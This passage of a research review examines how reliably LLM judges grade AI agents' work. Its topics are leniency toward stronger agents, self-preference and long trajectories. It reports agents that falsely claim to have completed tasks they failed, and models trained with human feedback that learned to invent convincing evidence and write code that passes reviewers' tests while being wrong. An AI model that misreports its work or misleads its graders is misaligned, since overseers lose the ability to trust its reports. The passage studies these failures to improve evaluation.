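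They illustrate this with a probability problem. Paul and Jesse each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the question is how likely the sum is to be even. It is even if both pick 2 or both pick an odd prime, so the answer is (1 + 25)/36, or 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but added the case where the sum is odd, and gave a probability of 1. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, identified the contradiction, worked out 13/18 and rejected the solution. GPT-4o left out the case where both pick 2 but made no other mistakes, and got 25/36. The same judge accepted this solution and repeated its false claim that both numbers must be odd. The judge could evidently solve the problem, but it followed GPT-4o's argument instead of working out the answer.

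To find out whether this is typical, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong solutions for three surface errors: contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or mathematical facts, and a missing final answer. The share of wrong solutions with at least one of these errors fell as the model that wrote them got stronger.

This supports the explanation but doesn't settle it. GPT-4.1-mini is itself a judge, so it may overlook more surface errors in strong models' polished solutions, which would exaggerate the trend. Surface errors and detection rates could also both change with capability without one causing the other. A more direct test would compare how often judges reject wrong solutions by the same model to the same problem, some with surface errors and some without.

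Work on mathematical proofs gives some further support. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) reports that small graders give inflated scores to wrong proofs that look like the right one. These graders tend to look for expected phrases, such as the name of a theorem. They did better without a marking scheme, because they then had to inspect the argument more closely.

### Better judges and newer models

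Zhou and colleagues found that two judges that reason at length before giving a verdict, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in "thinking" mode, still rejected fewer wrong solutions as the answering model got stronger. So did a much larger judge, Qwen3-235B, which they tested only on mathematics. The trend also persisted when they changed the prompt for Qwen2.5-72B, telling it in one version to solve the problem before grading and in another to check the solution step by step.

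A stronger judge helped in some cases, but GPT-4o's advantage over the smaller Qwen2.5-7B narrowed as the answering models improved. On the language-reasoning questions, both judges rejected fewer than half of the wrong answers by the strongest of three answering models, and Qwen2.5-7B rejected more of them than GPT-4o did.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with stronger models and human labels. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 recent olympiad-level problems. Mathematicians labelled 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions, and the three models judged the same steps. Claude was the weakest solver, with 4 of its 72 solutions completely correct, and all three judges caught its mistakes most easily.

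The other two models fit this ranking less well. GPT-5 produced more completely correct solutions than Gemini, yet Gemini's mistakes were the hardest for both models to catch. As a judge, Gemini also rejected about 15% of GPT-5's correct steps but only 7% of its own. The study pools steps from all the problems, so differences in which problems each model failed may have contributed. Even so, the results suggest that capability is a rough guide to how a judge's errors will differ between models, but isn't enough to predict them for a particular pair.

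The benchmark paper *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) considered using several cheaper models to judge whether a proof is correct, but rejected them after finding them either too inaccurate or significantly biased towards certain models.

### From single answers to trajectories

All of these experiments used written solutions to self-contained problems. The models that Zhou and colleagues tested date from 2024 and 2025, and today's agents and judges are considerably more capable. More importantly, a worked solution is a complete argument, so a judge with enough skill can check every line. An agent's trajectory may run to dozens of steps, and whether the agent succeeded depends on the state of a website, database or code repository that the judge may never see.

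Judges can miss more successes when trajectories are long. Zhou and colleagues' judges accepted most correct solutions, but Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of AgentRewardBench in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest third of trajectories and only 18% to 48% among the longest. When agents differ in how many steps they take, false rejection could therefore be the larger source of unequal errors, although it is a minor problem for single answers.

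A judge may also miss a failure because nothing in its input reveals the failure. Mohammadi (2026) examined this in *trajectory-judge* with a simulated customer-support desk. A script handles refund requests in the proper order: it identifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, issues a refund or escalates the case, and replies. Mohammadi copied these correct runs, changed one step in each copy, and replayed it. In one kind of fault, for example, the script issues the refund without checking eligibility. This produced 300 faulty trajectories of six kinds, to compare with 100 clean ones. Mohammadi knew what was wrong with each faulty trajectory, so no human had to label them.

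Four of the six kinds of fault, 200 trajectories in all, left the reply to the customer unchanged. Mohammadi gave a judge, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, only the customer's request and this reply. It flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty trajectories, depending on the kind of fault.

### Recall and paired discrimination

A judge's recall is the share of faulty trajectories it flags, which equals one minus its false-acceptance rate. The judge in this case can't have detected any faults, even though its recall was 76%, because it received exactly the same text for each faulty trajectory as for the clean run from which Mohammadi had made it.

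The judge flagged some kinds of reply more than others, whether or not anything had gone wrong. It flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds, but none of the 50 clean runs in which the script correctly escalated a request because the order was too old, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. Faults that can only occur when a refund is due therefore appeared easier to detect. Two months later, Mohammadi repeated the test with the same model, prompt and trajectories but a newer version of the software that runs the model. Recall on the same four kinds of fault fell to between 20% and 26%.

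Mohammadi's remedy is paired discrimination, the share of faulty trajectories that the judge flags minus the share of their clean originals that it flags. This is the *J* used earlier for judges, measured on matched pairs. The judge that read only the reply scored zero on each of the four kinds of fault.

The same model did far better when it received the whole trajectory and an instruction to check each step. It flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. Mohammadi then tested all four combinations of input and instruction, because both had changed.

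| Judge's input | Instruction | Clean runs flagged | Paired discrimination when the reply is unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Judge the reply | 23% | 0.00 |
| Request and reply | Check each step | 16% | −0.01 |
| All steps | Judge the reply | 0% | 0.69 |
| All steps | Check each step | 0% | 1.00 |

No instruction could help if the judge didn't see the script's steps, but even when it did, the instruction affected which errors it caught. When Mohammadi asked only about the reply, the judge caught every refund that the script had issued for the wrong amount or without an eligibility check, but only 6 of the 50 cases in which the script looked up the order a second time instead of reading the policy.

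Recall alone can be misleading. A smaller judge, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, flagged 397 of the 400 trajectories, so its recall was 99% but its paired discrimination was about zero.

### Hidden evidence and unrecognised evidence

One of the other two kinds of fault added an invented promise to the reply. The judge missed most of these cases even though it had all the evidence it needed. One reply told the customer that the agent had cancelled a subscription, though no step in the trajectory mentioned one. The judge went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure and returned "clean" with a confidence of 0.92. Mohammadi used four such sentences. The judge caught the one offering a voucher 8 times out of 8, and the other three once in 42 attempts. Taking a majority vote over three calls didn't help, because in most of the missed cases none of the three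 flagged the trajectory.

The remedy depends on why the judge missed the failure. If the evidence is missing from its input, only more information can help, not a more capable judge, a longer chain of reasoning or more votes. If the judge has the evidence but doesn't recognise its significance, as with the prime numbers and the invented promises, more information may not help, but a better judge or a more specific check might.

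Both can make error rates differ between agents. A judge that reads only final replies can accept more failures from an agent that ends its failed attempts with the same sort of message as its successful ones, even if that agent reasons no more coherently than its rivals.

Mohammadi's test can't show how large this effect is for real agents, because Mohammadi kept the agent fixed and chose the faults. Real mistakes may also differ from the chosen ones. When Mohammadi let Qwen2.5-14B handle 60 requests itself, a rule-based checker found 13 faulty runs, and in all of them the agent had stopped too early. The judge that checked each step caught 6 of the 13, compared with 44 of the 50 early stops that Mohammadi had created. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that false acceptance has to be measured on an agent's own errors, because a judge may be excellent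 at catching artificial errors and still miss the ones a given model tends to make.

Artificial faults are more useful for finding out what a judge overlooks. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) altered the records of research agents and found that several leading judges detected malformed tool calls more easily than claims unsupported by the agent's evidence. If stronger agents make fewer malformed tool calls, their remaining mistakes will be harder to catch on average, even if no individual mistake has become subtler.

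Li's comparison of coding agents is the closest counterpart, for agents, to Zhou and colleagues' experiment. Much newer judges also accepted more failures by stronger agents on the same tasks. Li observed existing agents and did not vary their capability experimentally. The judges saw only the problem and the patch, so they could also miss failures that depend on code elsewhere in the project. Li's result could therefore reflect mistakes that are harder to recognise, mistakes whose evidence lies outside the patch, or both. One could separate these explanations by giving the judges the surrounding code and the test results, then checking whether they still accept more failures by stronger agents.

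## Whether confident reports or a shared model family make judges lenient

Judges may also accept failures for reasons unrelated to how subtle the mistakes are. A trajectory usually contains the agent's own account of its work, and a judge that relies on this account will be lenient toward agents that report success even when they fail. A judge may also favour agents built on its own model or a related one.

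### Confident reports of failed tasks

In the cereal example from Lù and colleagues, the agent's closing message may have misled the judge, or the judge may have overlooked the missing checkout. A single case isn't enough to tell which.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked for such cases in 9,876 attempts by eight models at the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench. Advani sorted the 1,730 failed attempts by the wording of the agent's last message. In 36%, the agent claimed to have completed the task, which Advani calls a false success. In 44%, it admitted that it could not finish, handed the customer to a human, or asked whether to proceed. The rest were ambiguous. Human labels agreed with this sorting in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

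The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. If judges tend to accept false claims of success, differences this large could make their error rates vary widely between agents. For example, a judge that accepts 60% of false successes and 20% of other failures would accept about 25% of GPT-5.2's failures and 52% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's.

Advani had five models judge a sample of 295 trajectories under several prompts. In every combination of judge and prompt, the judge rated false successes as more complete than admitted failures. When a false success and an admitted failure were paired at random, the false success got the more favourable score 70% to 82% of the time. Both are failures, so this is a real difference in leniency. But the closing message may not be the cause, because the rest of the trajectory differs too. For instance,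 an agent that hands the customer over may never have attempted the refund.

The closing message does not seem to be the main cause of leniency, because removing it did not make judges much better. Advani measured how often a judge scored a false success below a real one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. Removing the message raised this rate from 58% to 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best result for any judge, and from 49% to 52% for GPT-4o. The rate fell slightly for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

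Advani also used AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate apps for email, payments and shopping. The agents write no closing message there, and the judges saw only the list of app calls, in some cases with the task. The best judge scored 54%, which is little evidence about accuracy because the test compared false successes with admitted failures. A perfect judge would reject both and also score about 50%. Advani nevertheless counts the result as another failure of the judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores of 27% to 37% are more informative, because they mean that it again rated the false successes as more complete than the admitted failures, even without a confident message.

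The best evidence that wording matters comes from a small preliminary test in which Advani rewrote admissions of failure as confident reports of success. This changed the judges' verdicts in roughly 20% to 25% of cases. But the rewriting both removed an honest admission and added a false claim, so a judge influenced only by admissions would also change its verdicts.

An agent's account can also help the judge. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, gave judges three screenshots and a text description of the screens from each attempt at a phone task. Adding the agent's reasoning raised the accuracy of a GPT-5 mini judge from 86.9% to 90.1% and left that of a Qwen judge at 84.3%. On balance, the reasoning didn't mislead these judges, though overall accuracy could hide a rise in false acceptance.

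### Training on human approval

Training may teach models to be convincing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If people rate some wrong answers highly, the model can raise its predicted ratings by producing more answers like them.

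*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models. One answered questions about long passages and gave arguments for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Reviewers had three minutes to check an answer or ten minutes to check a program, which they could run on their own test cases. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

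| Task | Training signal | False acceptance before | False acceptance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Human ratings of answers to such questions | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | General preferences from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase. The models had barely improved at the tasks, so reviewers can become more lenient toward a model even when it hasn't become much more capable.

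After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The programming model's wrong programs became harder to read and often passed all of the three to five tests a reviewer wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% but failed the reviewer's first test.

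The programming result depends partly on how Wen and colleagues set up the training. They rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, to imitate reviewers in a pilot study who wrote 2.4 simple tests per program on average. When they rewarded actual correctness instead, the models got better at the tasks and misled reviewers far less often.

The programs came without any closing message, so whatever misled the human reviewers was in the code. Those reviewers were hurried and may not be a good guide to AI judges, but if training has a similar effect on AI judges, hiding an agent's messages from them won't remove it.

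### Li's randomised test of closing messages

Li directly tested how closing messages affect AI judges, using 21 of the coding agents and 100 problems, for 2,100 combinations. For each combination, the judges graded the patch alone, the patch with the agent's closing message, and the patch with a message the same agent wrote about another problem. The third version tests whether a message from the agent makes a judge more lenient even when it has nothing to do with the patch.

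Li compared the verdicts with fresh ones on the patch alone. Fresh verdicts were necessary because the judges changed 8% to 12% of their original verdicts when they saw the same patch again. The next table gives the change in false acceptance, in percentage points, based on about 820 failed patches per judge.

| Judge | Own message | 95% interval | Message about another problem |
|---|---|---|---|
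| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −1.5 | −4.2 to +1.0 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.5 | −2.8 to +1.7 | −0.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +0.6 | −1.8 to +3.5 | −0.1 |

Li predicted that the agent's own closing message would raise false acceptance, but no test supported this. The intervals rule out average rises of more than about 1 point for Gemini, 1.7 for GPT-5 mini and 3.5 for GPT-6 Sol. The messages didn't noticeably change how often judges accepted successful patches either. In the main study, the same judges accepted failures by the stronger half of the coding agents over 20 points more often than failures by the weaker half. Closing messages can't explain that gap, because the judges didn't see them there.

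The effect could average near zero overall and still differ between agents. With Gemini as the judge, the average effect on an agent's failures ranged from −20 to +11 points across agents, and a permutation test suggested that this variation was more than chance (p = 0.032). The other two judges showed no sign of such variation. Li ran many comparisons of this kind, with few failed patches per agent, so the Gemini result may well be a fluke.

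The experiment also doesn't show what happens when a judge reads a full trajectory. A judge can check a short message against a patch because the patch is the work itself. In a customer-service conversation, the agent may make claims throughout, and whether it issued a refund may depend on one tool call among many. When the judge receives only the request and the final reply, as in one of Mohammadi's conditions, the agent's account is nearly all the evidence it has.

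Li also compared a message with no message, whereas Advani replaced an admission with a claim of success. If some of the coding agents' messages admitted problems and others claimed success, their effects could cancel out. A better test for full trajectories would keep every action and tool result the same and change only what the agent writes about them, in both successful and failed attempts.

### Separating family preference from capability

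A judge may accept more failures from its own model family because that family includes the strongest agent. If strong agents' failures are harder to recognise, judges from every family will accept more of them. To test whether a judge favours its own family, one therefore has to compare it with judges from other families on the same agents.

| | Accepts agent X's failures | Accepts other agents' failures | Gap |
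|---|---|---|---|
| Judge from X's family | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Judges from other families | 35% | 20% | 15 points |

Judges with no connection to agent X also accept its failures 15 points more often than other agents' failures, so only the remaining 5 points could be family preference. This difference-in-differences comparison removes the judge's general leniency and anything about agent X that affects all judges equally. It assumes that the judge would have shown the same 15-point gap as the others if it had no family preference. That can be wrong, for example if the judge is unusually bad at spotting the kind of mistake that agent X makes.

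Wang and colleagues made this comparison for GPT-5 mini and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which each served as both a phone agent and a judge. They tried six ways of presenting trajectories to the judge, including a simple one that mainly showed it up to 48 screenshots. The first two columns of the next table give false-acceptance rates, and the other judges' gap is calculated from the published figures.

| Judge and method | Own failures | Others' failures | Judge's gap | Other judges' gap | Difference (95% interval) |
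|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, all six | 23.3% | 8.7% | +14.6 | +12.5 | +2.1 (−3.4 to +7.8) |
| GPT-5 mini, simple method | 37.5% | 10.7% | +26.8 | +15.8 | +11.0 (+0.8 to +21.0) |
| Qwen, all six | 13.4% | 31.7% | −18.3 | −9.5 | −8.8 (−11.6 to −5.8) |
| Qwen, simple method | 11.9% | 26.7% | −14.8 | −11.6 | −3.2 (−8.3 to +2.2) |

GPT-5 mini was the most successful agent on all six phone benchmarks, and other judges were almost as lenient toward it as it was toward itself, so its raw figures are weak evidence of strong favouritism. Qwen was harsher on its own failures than other judges were. Only the simple method with GPT-5 mini suggests that a judge prefers itself, and that estimate rests on 56 failed trajectories. In that case, the judge overstated GPT-5 mini's success rate by 4.6 points, compared with 1.8 to 5.1 points for the other three agents.

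### Family preference on web and customer-service tasks

Li found similarly mixed results in the AgentRewardBench verdicts. A Claude 3.7 judge accepted Claude's failures 5.7 points more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks (95% interval 0.6 to 10.7). But all 15 evaluators averaged a 5.0-point difference, which leaves less than a point for family preference. A Llama judge accepted Llama's failures 7.9 points less often, close to the evaluators' average of −6.7. A Qwen judge accepted Qwen's successes 10.8 points more often. Only these 3 of the 14 same-family contrasts had intervals that excluded zero, and the Llama judge's difference was toward harshness.

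In the τ-bench conversations, the estimate of Claude Opus 5.5's leniency toward Claude depends heavily on which judges it is compared with. Opus 5.5 accepted failures by Claude 3.5 Sonnet 22.8 points more often than failures by GPT-4o on the same tasks. The gap was 16.6 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 19.3 points for GPT-5 mini, even though GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o both come from OpenAI. Opus 5.5's gap was therefore about 5 points larger than the average for these two judges. GPT-6 Sol, however, accepted Claude's failures 4.7 points less often than GPT-4o's, and including it in the average raises the estimate for Opus 5.5 to about 12 points.

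GPT-6 Sol may not belong in that average. It was also much less likely to recognise Claude's successes, and in nearly a third of the successes it missed, it cited a procedural rule that Claude often broke. Its harshness may therefore have little to do with model family. Comparing only two agents can't separate family preference from other differences between them.

Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, report a clearer preference. Their judges scored customer-service conversations on a seven-point scale. Claude Opus 4.8 generally gave higher scores than GPT-5.5, and the gap was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for others. The same comparison between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 gave 0.67 points.

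Both comparisons set an Anthropic judge against an OpenAI judge, so they can't show whether the first was too generous to Claude agents or the second too harsh. They also include both successful and failed conversations, so one can't convert the extra points into a false-acceptance rate, and some of the extra points might reflect real quality that OpenAI's judges missed.

The preference did not change the overall ranking of agents, but it could affect decisions based on a fixed threshold. If a company releases only agents that average at least 5 out of 7, an extra 0.75 points would pass an agent that should have scored 4.5. Bodhwani and colleagues therefore recommend setting such thresholds with a judge from another family.

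### Models that accept their own mistakes

The strongest evidence that models are lenient toward themselves comes from questions about medical images. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small vision-language models, which take images and text as input, answer questions from five datasets. Each model then judged the wrong answers of all six without being told which model had written them.

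The statistical model accounted for some judges being more lenient in general and some models' wrong answers being easier to accept. All six judges were still more likely to accept their own wrong answers than comparable ones from other models, with odds of acceptance 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. A judge that would accept half of the comparable answers from other models would accept about 70% of its own at the lower figure and 90% at the higher one.

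The judge's own errors could explain this without any favouritism. A model grading its own wrong answers sees only questions that it got wrong, whereas it can answer some of the questions that other models got wrong. When Jin and colleagues asked the models to solve the questions again without showing them the earlier wrong answer, the models repeated the same or a compatible mistake 79.0% of the time. A judge that misreads an image in the same way as the model it is grading will accept the mistake whether or not it recognises the answer as its own.

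The same could happen when a judge and an agent share a model and both misread a web page. But a trajectory often contains evidence that a single image doesn't, such as an error message or a later page, which may reveal the mistake. The effect should also be weaker between different models in the same family than between copies of one model. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet come from the same developer but may make quite different mistakes.

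To catch shared mistakes, Jin and colleagues identified a visual detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative, and had the model describe only that detail, without seeing either answer. This check overturned 23.9% of the false acceptances, but also 12.1% of the correct ones.

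## Web and phone agents checked against human labels

AgentRewardBench shows how judges treat different agents, because human experts labelled every attempt. Its four agents run on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.3, which date from 2024 and early 2025. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) calculated the agents' success rates from the expert labels on all 1,302 attempts. Because Llama can't process images and has no attempts at the tasks built around them, Huang also compared the agents on the three groups of tasks that all four attempted, giving each group equal weight.

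| Agent | Success on all its tasks | Success on shared groups (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.9% | 30.0% (25.0 to 35.6) |
| GPT-4o | 32.8% | 27.6% (22.0 to 33.5) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 23.6% | 18.7% (15.1 to 23.0) |
| Llama 3.3 | 18.1% | 15.4% (10.9 to 20.8) |

Overall, the experts judged 27.8% of the trajectories successful. The benchmarks' own rule-based checks gave a figure 8.6 points lower, because they rejected 42.3% of the successes. A GPT-4o-mini judge gave a figure 7.9 points higher and accepted 18.0% of the failures. These figures imply that it also rejected about 18% of the successes. Its two error rates were about equal, but it accepted more failures than it rejected successes because there were 2.6 times as many failures.

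The expert labels are uncertain. The 89.3% agreement between experts was measured for one agent on one benchmark, as Wang and colleagues point out, so we can't tell from it whether experts find some agents harder to label than others.

### Leniency on the same tasks

Li analysed 1,106 of these trajectories, from 300 tasks, with verdicts from 14 language-model judges and the rule-based checks. All 15 evaluators accepted Llama's failures less often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, by an average of 6.7 points (range 0.9 to 11.3), and Claude's more often, by an average of 5.0 points (range 0.3 to 11.9). The 95% interval excluded zero for 12 evaluators for Llama and 7 for Claude.

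Judges thus tended to accept a larger share of failures from agents with higher success rates. They also tended to recognise a slightly smaller share of those agents' successes, with a negative correlation between success rate and recognition for 12 of the 15 judges. Both tendencies make it harder for a judge to tell a strong web agent's successes from its failures. By contrast, in Zhou and colleagues' experiment with written solutions, judges recognised stronger models' correct answers more often.

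All 15 evaluators graded the same trajectories, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a capability trend than it looks. If Llama's failures happened to be obvious, perhaps because it often got stuck on a page, every evaluator would reject more of them. The sample for a claim about capability is four agents, however many evaluators grade them. Four agents can be ordered in 24 ways, so even a perfect match between success and leniency would occur by chance about 4% of the time, and a perfect match or a perfect reversal about 8%. Li's test of the actual pattern gave p = 0.17.

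The agents also differ in more than capability. Llama is the only one that can't process images. GPT-4o's success rate was only 1.7 points below Claude's in Li's data, yet judges treated its trajectories much like those of the other agents. Only 1 of its 30 contrasts, for failures and successes combined, had an interval that excluded zero. Unless the difference in how judges treated the two agents was due to chance, something besides success rate must have made judges more likely to accept Claude's failures.

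Li also ran the shuffling test for differential error on each of the 15 evaluators separately. For 9 of them, verdicts varied between agents more than expected by chance at the 5% level. After a correction for the false alarms expected from running 15 tests, only 5 of the 14 language-model judges showed differential error, fewer than the half Li had required in advance.

The other nine judges may still have unequal error rates. Each task has at most four trajectories, which limits what the test can detect. The test also combines an agent's successes and failures, so leniency toward Claude's failures can cancel out harshness toward its successes. When Li used a version that separates successes from failures, it again found differential error for five judges, though not exactly the same five.

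### Failures on tasks that other agents solved

Another pattern in Li's data can shift the overall error rates in the opposite direction. The 14 language-model judges accepted an average of 12.4% of failures on tasks that no other agent solved, compared with 23% to 26% on tasks that at least one other agent solved.

Weaker agents fail more of the tasks that others solve, so a judge that accepts failures more often on those tasks will have a higher overall false-acceptance rate for weaker agents. Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks. Both fail 60, both solve 5, only the stronger one solves 25, and only the weaker one solves 10. Whichever agent made the attempt, the judge accepts 12% of failures on tasks the other agent also failed and 25% on tasks the other agent solved. It would then accept about 14% of the stronger agent's failures and 16% of the weaker agent's.

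| | Failures the other agent shares | Failures the other agent avoided | Accepted on average | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger agent | 60 | 10 | 9.7 of 70 | 13.9% |
| Weaker agent | 60 | 25 | 13.5 of 85 | 15.8% |

The judge's overall false-acceptance rate is 2 points higher for the weaker agent, even though its rate on each task is the same for both agents. If its rate were 5 points higher for the stronger agent on every task, the stronger agent would have the higher overall rate. The overall rates alone can't show how much of a difference comes from the tasks each agent fails and how much from the judge being more lenient toward one agent. For one GPT-4o judge, overall false-acceptance rates ranged from 4.7% to 17.9% across agents.

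The task-level pattern may arise because failures on solvable tasks are more likely to be near misses, though whether other agents solved a task doesn't directly measure how close a given attempt came. Expert mistakes could also contribute, because a success that an expert wrongly labels as a failure is probably on a task that other agents can solve. The mix of benchmarks matters too. When Li adjusted for the agent and the benchmark, the effect roughly halved and was clearly above zero for only 4 of the 15 evaluators. In Li's coding data, the effect has the opposite sign.

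Whatever its cause, the pattern makes judges less accurate on the tasks that decide a comparison, where one agent succeeded and the other failed. On those tasks, the evaluators accepted 21.8% of failed attempts, compared with 13.0% on tasks that both agents failed. They recognised successes about equally well, accepting 76.7% on the deciding tasks and 80.1% on tasks where both agents succeeded. Their *J*, the share of successes accepted minus the share of failures accepted, was therefore 0.55 where the agents' outcomes differed and 0.67 where they matched.

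### Successes in long trajectories

False rejection can vary even more. The next table shows the share of successes each judge recognised in short and long trajectories, using figures that Ameur and colleagues cite. AER is a judge design from earlier work, and the longest third of trajectories includes runs that hit the step limit.

| Judge | Shortest third | Longest third |
|---|---|---|
| AER | 84.0% | 18.2% |
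| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.6% | 47.7% |

Differences this large could easily outweigh leniency toward failures. If an agent succeeds on a third of its tasks, the GPT-4o judge will mark 88.4% of those successes as successes when all of them are short, but only 62.4% when half are long. That lowers the agent's score by almost 9 points, whereas accepting an extra 5% of its failures would raise it by just over 3.

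Ameur and colleagues caution that length alone may not cause the drop. Long runs may come from harder tasks, whose results are also harder to check. The judges also see only the final page, so they can miss a success if the agent completes the task and then moves to another page. A judge that saw every page might do much better on runs of the same length.

Label errors could also produce part of the drop if successes are rare among long trajectories. If 10 of 100 long trajectories succeed and the experts mislabel 5 failures as successes, a perfect judge would accept only 10 of the 15 labelled successes, or 67%. Adding harmless steps to successful trajectories could test whether length itself changes the verdicts.

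### A changed winner and many missed differences

In Huang's analysis, the experts rank Claude first, ahead of GPT-4o, but the GPT-4o-mini judge reverses that order. The gap in the experts' scores is only 1.1 points, or about four tasks in 350. Since two experts disagreed about roughly one trajectory in ten, a different group of experts might also have put GPT-4o first. The order varies with the type of task. Claude did best on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, and GPT-4o did best on two of the other three groups.

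The judge and the new winner both come from OpenAI, but that is weak evidence of favouritism because such a small error can change the ranking.

Li compared all six pairs of agents under each of the 15 evaluators, 90 comparisons in all. The evaluator's order differed from the experts' in four. In three of these, a GPT-4o-mini judge put GPT-4o ahead of Claude. In the fourth, which is more serious, the rule-based checks put Qwen ahead of GPT-4o, although the experts had GPT-4o 9 points ahead. Replacing a language-model judge with fixed rules therefore doesn't guarantee a correct ranking.

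None of the four was a confident reversal, in which the judge's verdicts and the expert labels show statistically clear differences in opposite directions. The evaluators erred mainly by missing real differences. In 27 of the 90 comparisons, the expert labels established which agent was better but the evaluator's verdicts did not. In two others, the verdicts showed a clear difference that the labels did not.

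Unequal error rates seem to have helped the evaluators agree with the experts here. Li simulated judges with the same overall accuracy but no differential error, and these disagreed with the experts' conclusions in about half of the comparisons, while the real evaluators disagreed in 32%. Claude's true lead over Llama was 16 points, which a judge with a *J* of 0.60 and equal error rates would shrink to 9.6. For the five evaluators with a clear differential error on this pair, the unequal error rates widened the gap by 7.5 to 12.2 points, at least enough to offset the shrinkage.

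The same bias could still make one of two equally good agents look better. The evidence also depends heavily on Llama, which was in 8 of the 10 comparisons where Li found a significant difference in judge error rates between agents.

### Online-Mind2Web

In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested six web agents on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. At least two people labelled each attempt, and a third settled any disagreement.

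The results suggest that earlier scores overstated some agents' success much more than others'. The reported success rates of OpenAI's Operator and the agent Browser Use were both close to 90% on WebVoyager, an older benchmark with an AI judge. On the new tasks, human graders found that Operator succeeded 61% of the time, while Browser Use did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024.

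The new tasks were also harder, so the difference can't all be due to the AI judge. Xue and colleagues wrote a basic agent that only searched Google and opened a result. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. Isolating the judge's effect requires comparing human and AI verdicts on the same attempts.

*WebRetriever* (2026) gives such figures for three of the agents. The next table shows how often each judge agreed with the human labels.

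| Method | Judge model | SeeAct | Agent-E | Browser Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Evaluation | GPT-4o | 84.7% | 85.0% | 76.0% |
| Autonomous Evaluation | o4-mini | 79.7% | 85.7% | 86.0% |
| WebJudge | GPT-4o | 86.7% | 86.0% | 81.4% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 85.3% | 86.3% | 89.3% |
| NavEval | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.5% | 97.4% | 97.1% |

Autonomous Evaluation uses only the last screenshot and the list of actions. Xue and colleagues developed WebJudge, which first lists what the task requires, then selects the relevant screenshots and decides from those and the actions. They left out the agent's final message because they found that such messages often contain false statements that mislead the judge.

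Both methods agreed with humans least often on Browser Use when GPT-4o was the judge, and most often on Browser Use when o4-mini was. With 300 tasks per agent, chance could explain differences of up to about 6 points, but not the 9-point gap between SeeAct and Browser Use in the first row. The agent that is hardest to judge can change with the judge model, which no single ranking of agents by capability would predict. Agreement combines both kinds of error, so these figures can't show whether the judges scored an agent too high or too low.

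NavEval, the method proposed in *WebRetriever*, has the highest agreement with human labels and the smallest differences between agents. It also examines the requests that the browser sends to the website, which can reveal whether the agent actually applied a search filter. NavEval also used a newer judge model, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the extra evidence. Even with this level of agreement, in Dorner and colleagues' worst case, NavEval could reverse a true gap of almost 6 points between SeeAct and Agent-E.

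### Phone agents

The phone benchmark by Wang and colleagues covers agents with a wider range of ability. Four agents attempted 289 tasks in 59 apps, producing 931 trajectories. Two to four people independently labelled each trajectory, with 88.4% agreement between pairs, and discussed any disagreements. Pooling the published results gives success rates of 78% for GPT-5 mini, 53% for UI-TARS, 39% for Llama 3.3 and 36% for Qwen2.5-VL.

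In the own-family test, even judges built on other models falsely accepted failures more often when the agent was GPT-5 mini, the strongest, and less often when it was Qwen, the weakest, as a capability trend would predict.

That comparison doesn't hold the task fixed. But if failures on phones resemble those on the web, the mix of tasks probably doesn't explain the leniency toward GPT-5 mini. A strong agent's failures are more often on tasks that no other agent solved, and web judges accepted fewer failures on those tasks.

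To see what kinds of failure judges accept, Wang and colleagues examined the trajectories that at least four of five judging methods got wrong, separately for judges built on GPT-5 mini and on Qwen. Of the 48 errors shared by the GPT-5 mini judges, 30 were false rejections, often because the agent had completed the task earlier and the last screenshot showed something else. The Qwen judges mostly made the opposite error, accepting failures in 71 of their 78 shared errors.

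| Accepted failure | GPT-5 mini judges | Qwen judges |
|---|---|---|
| The agent broke a requirement of the task | 5 | 27 |
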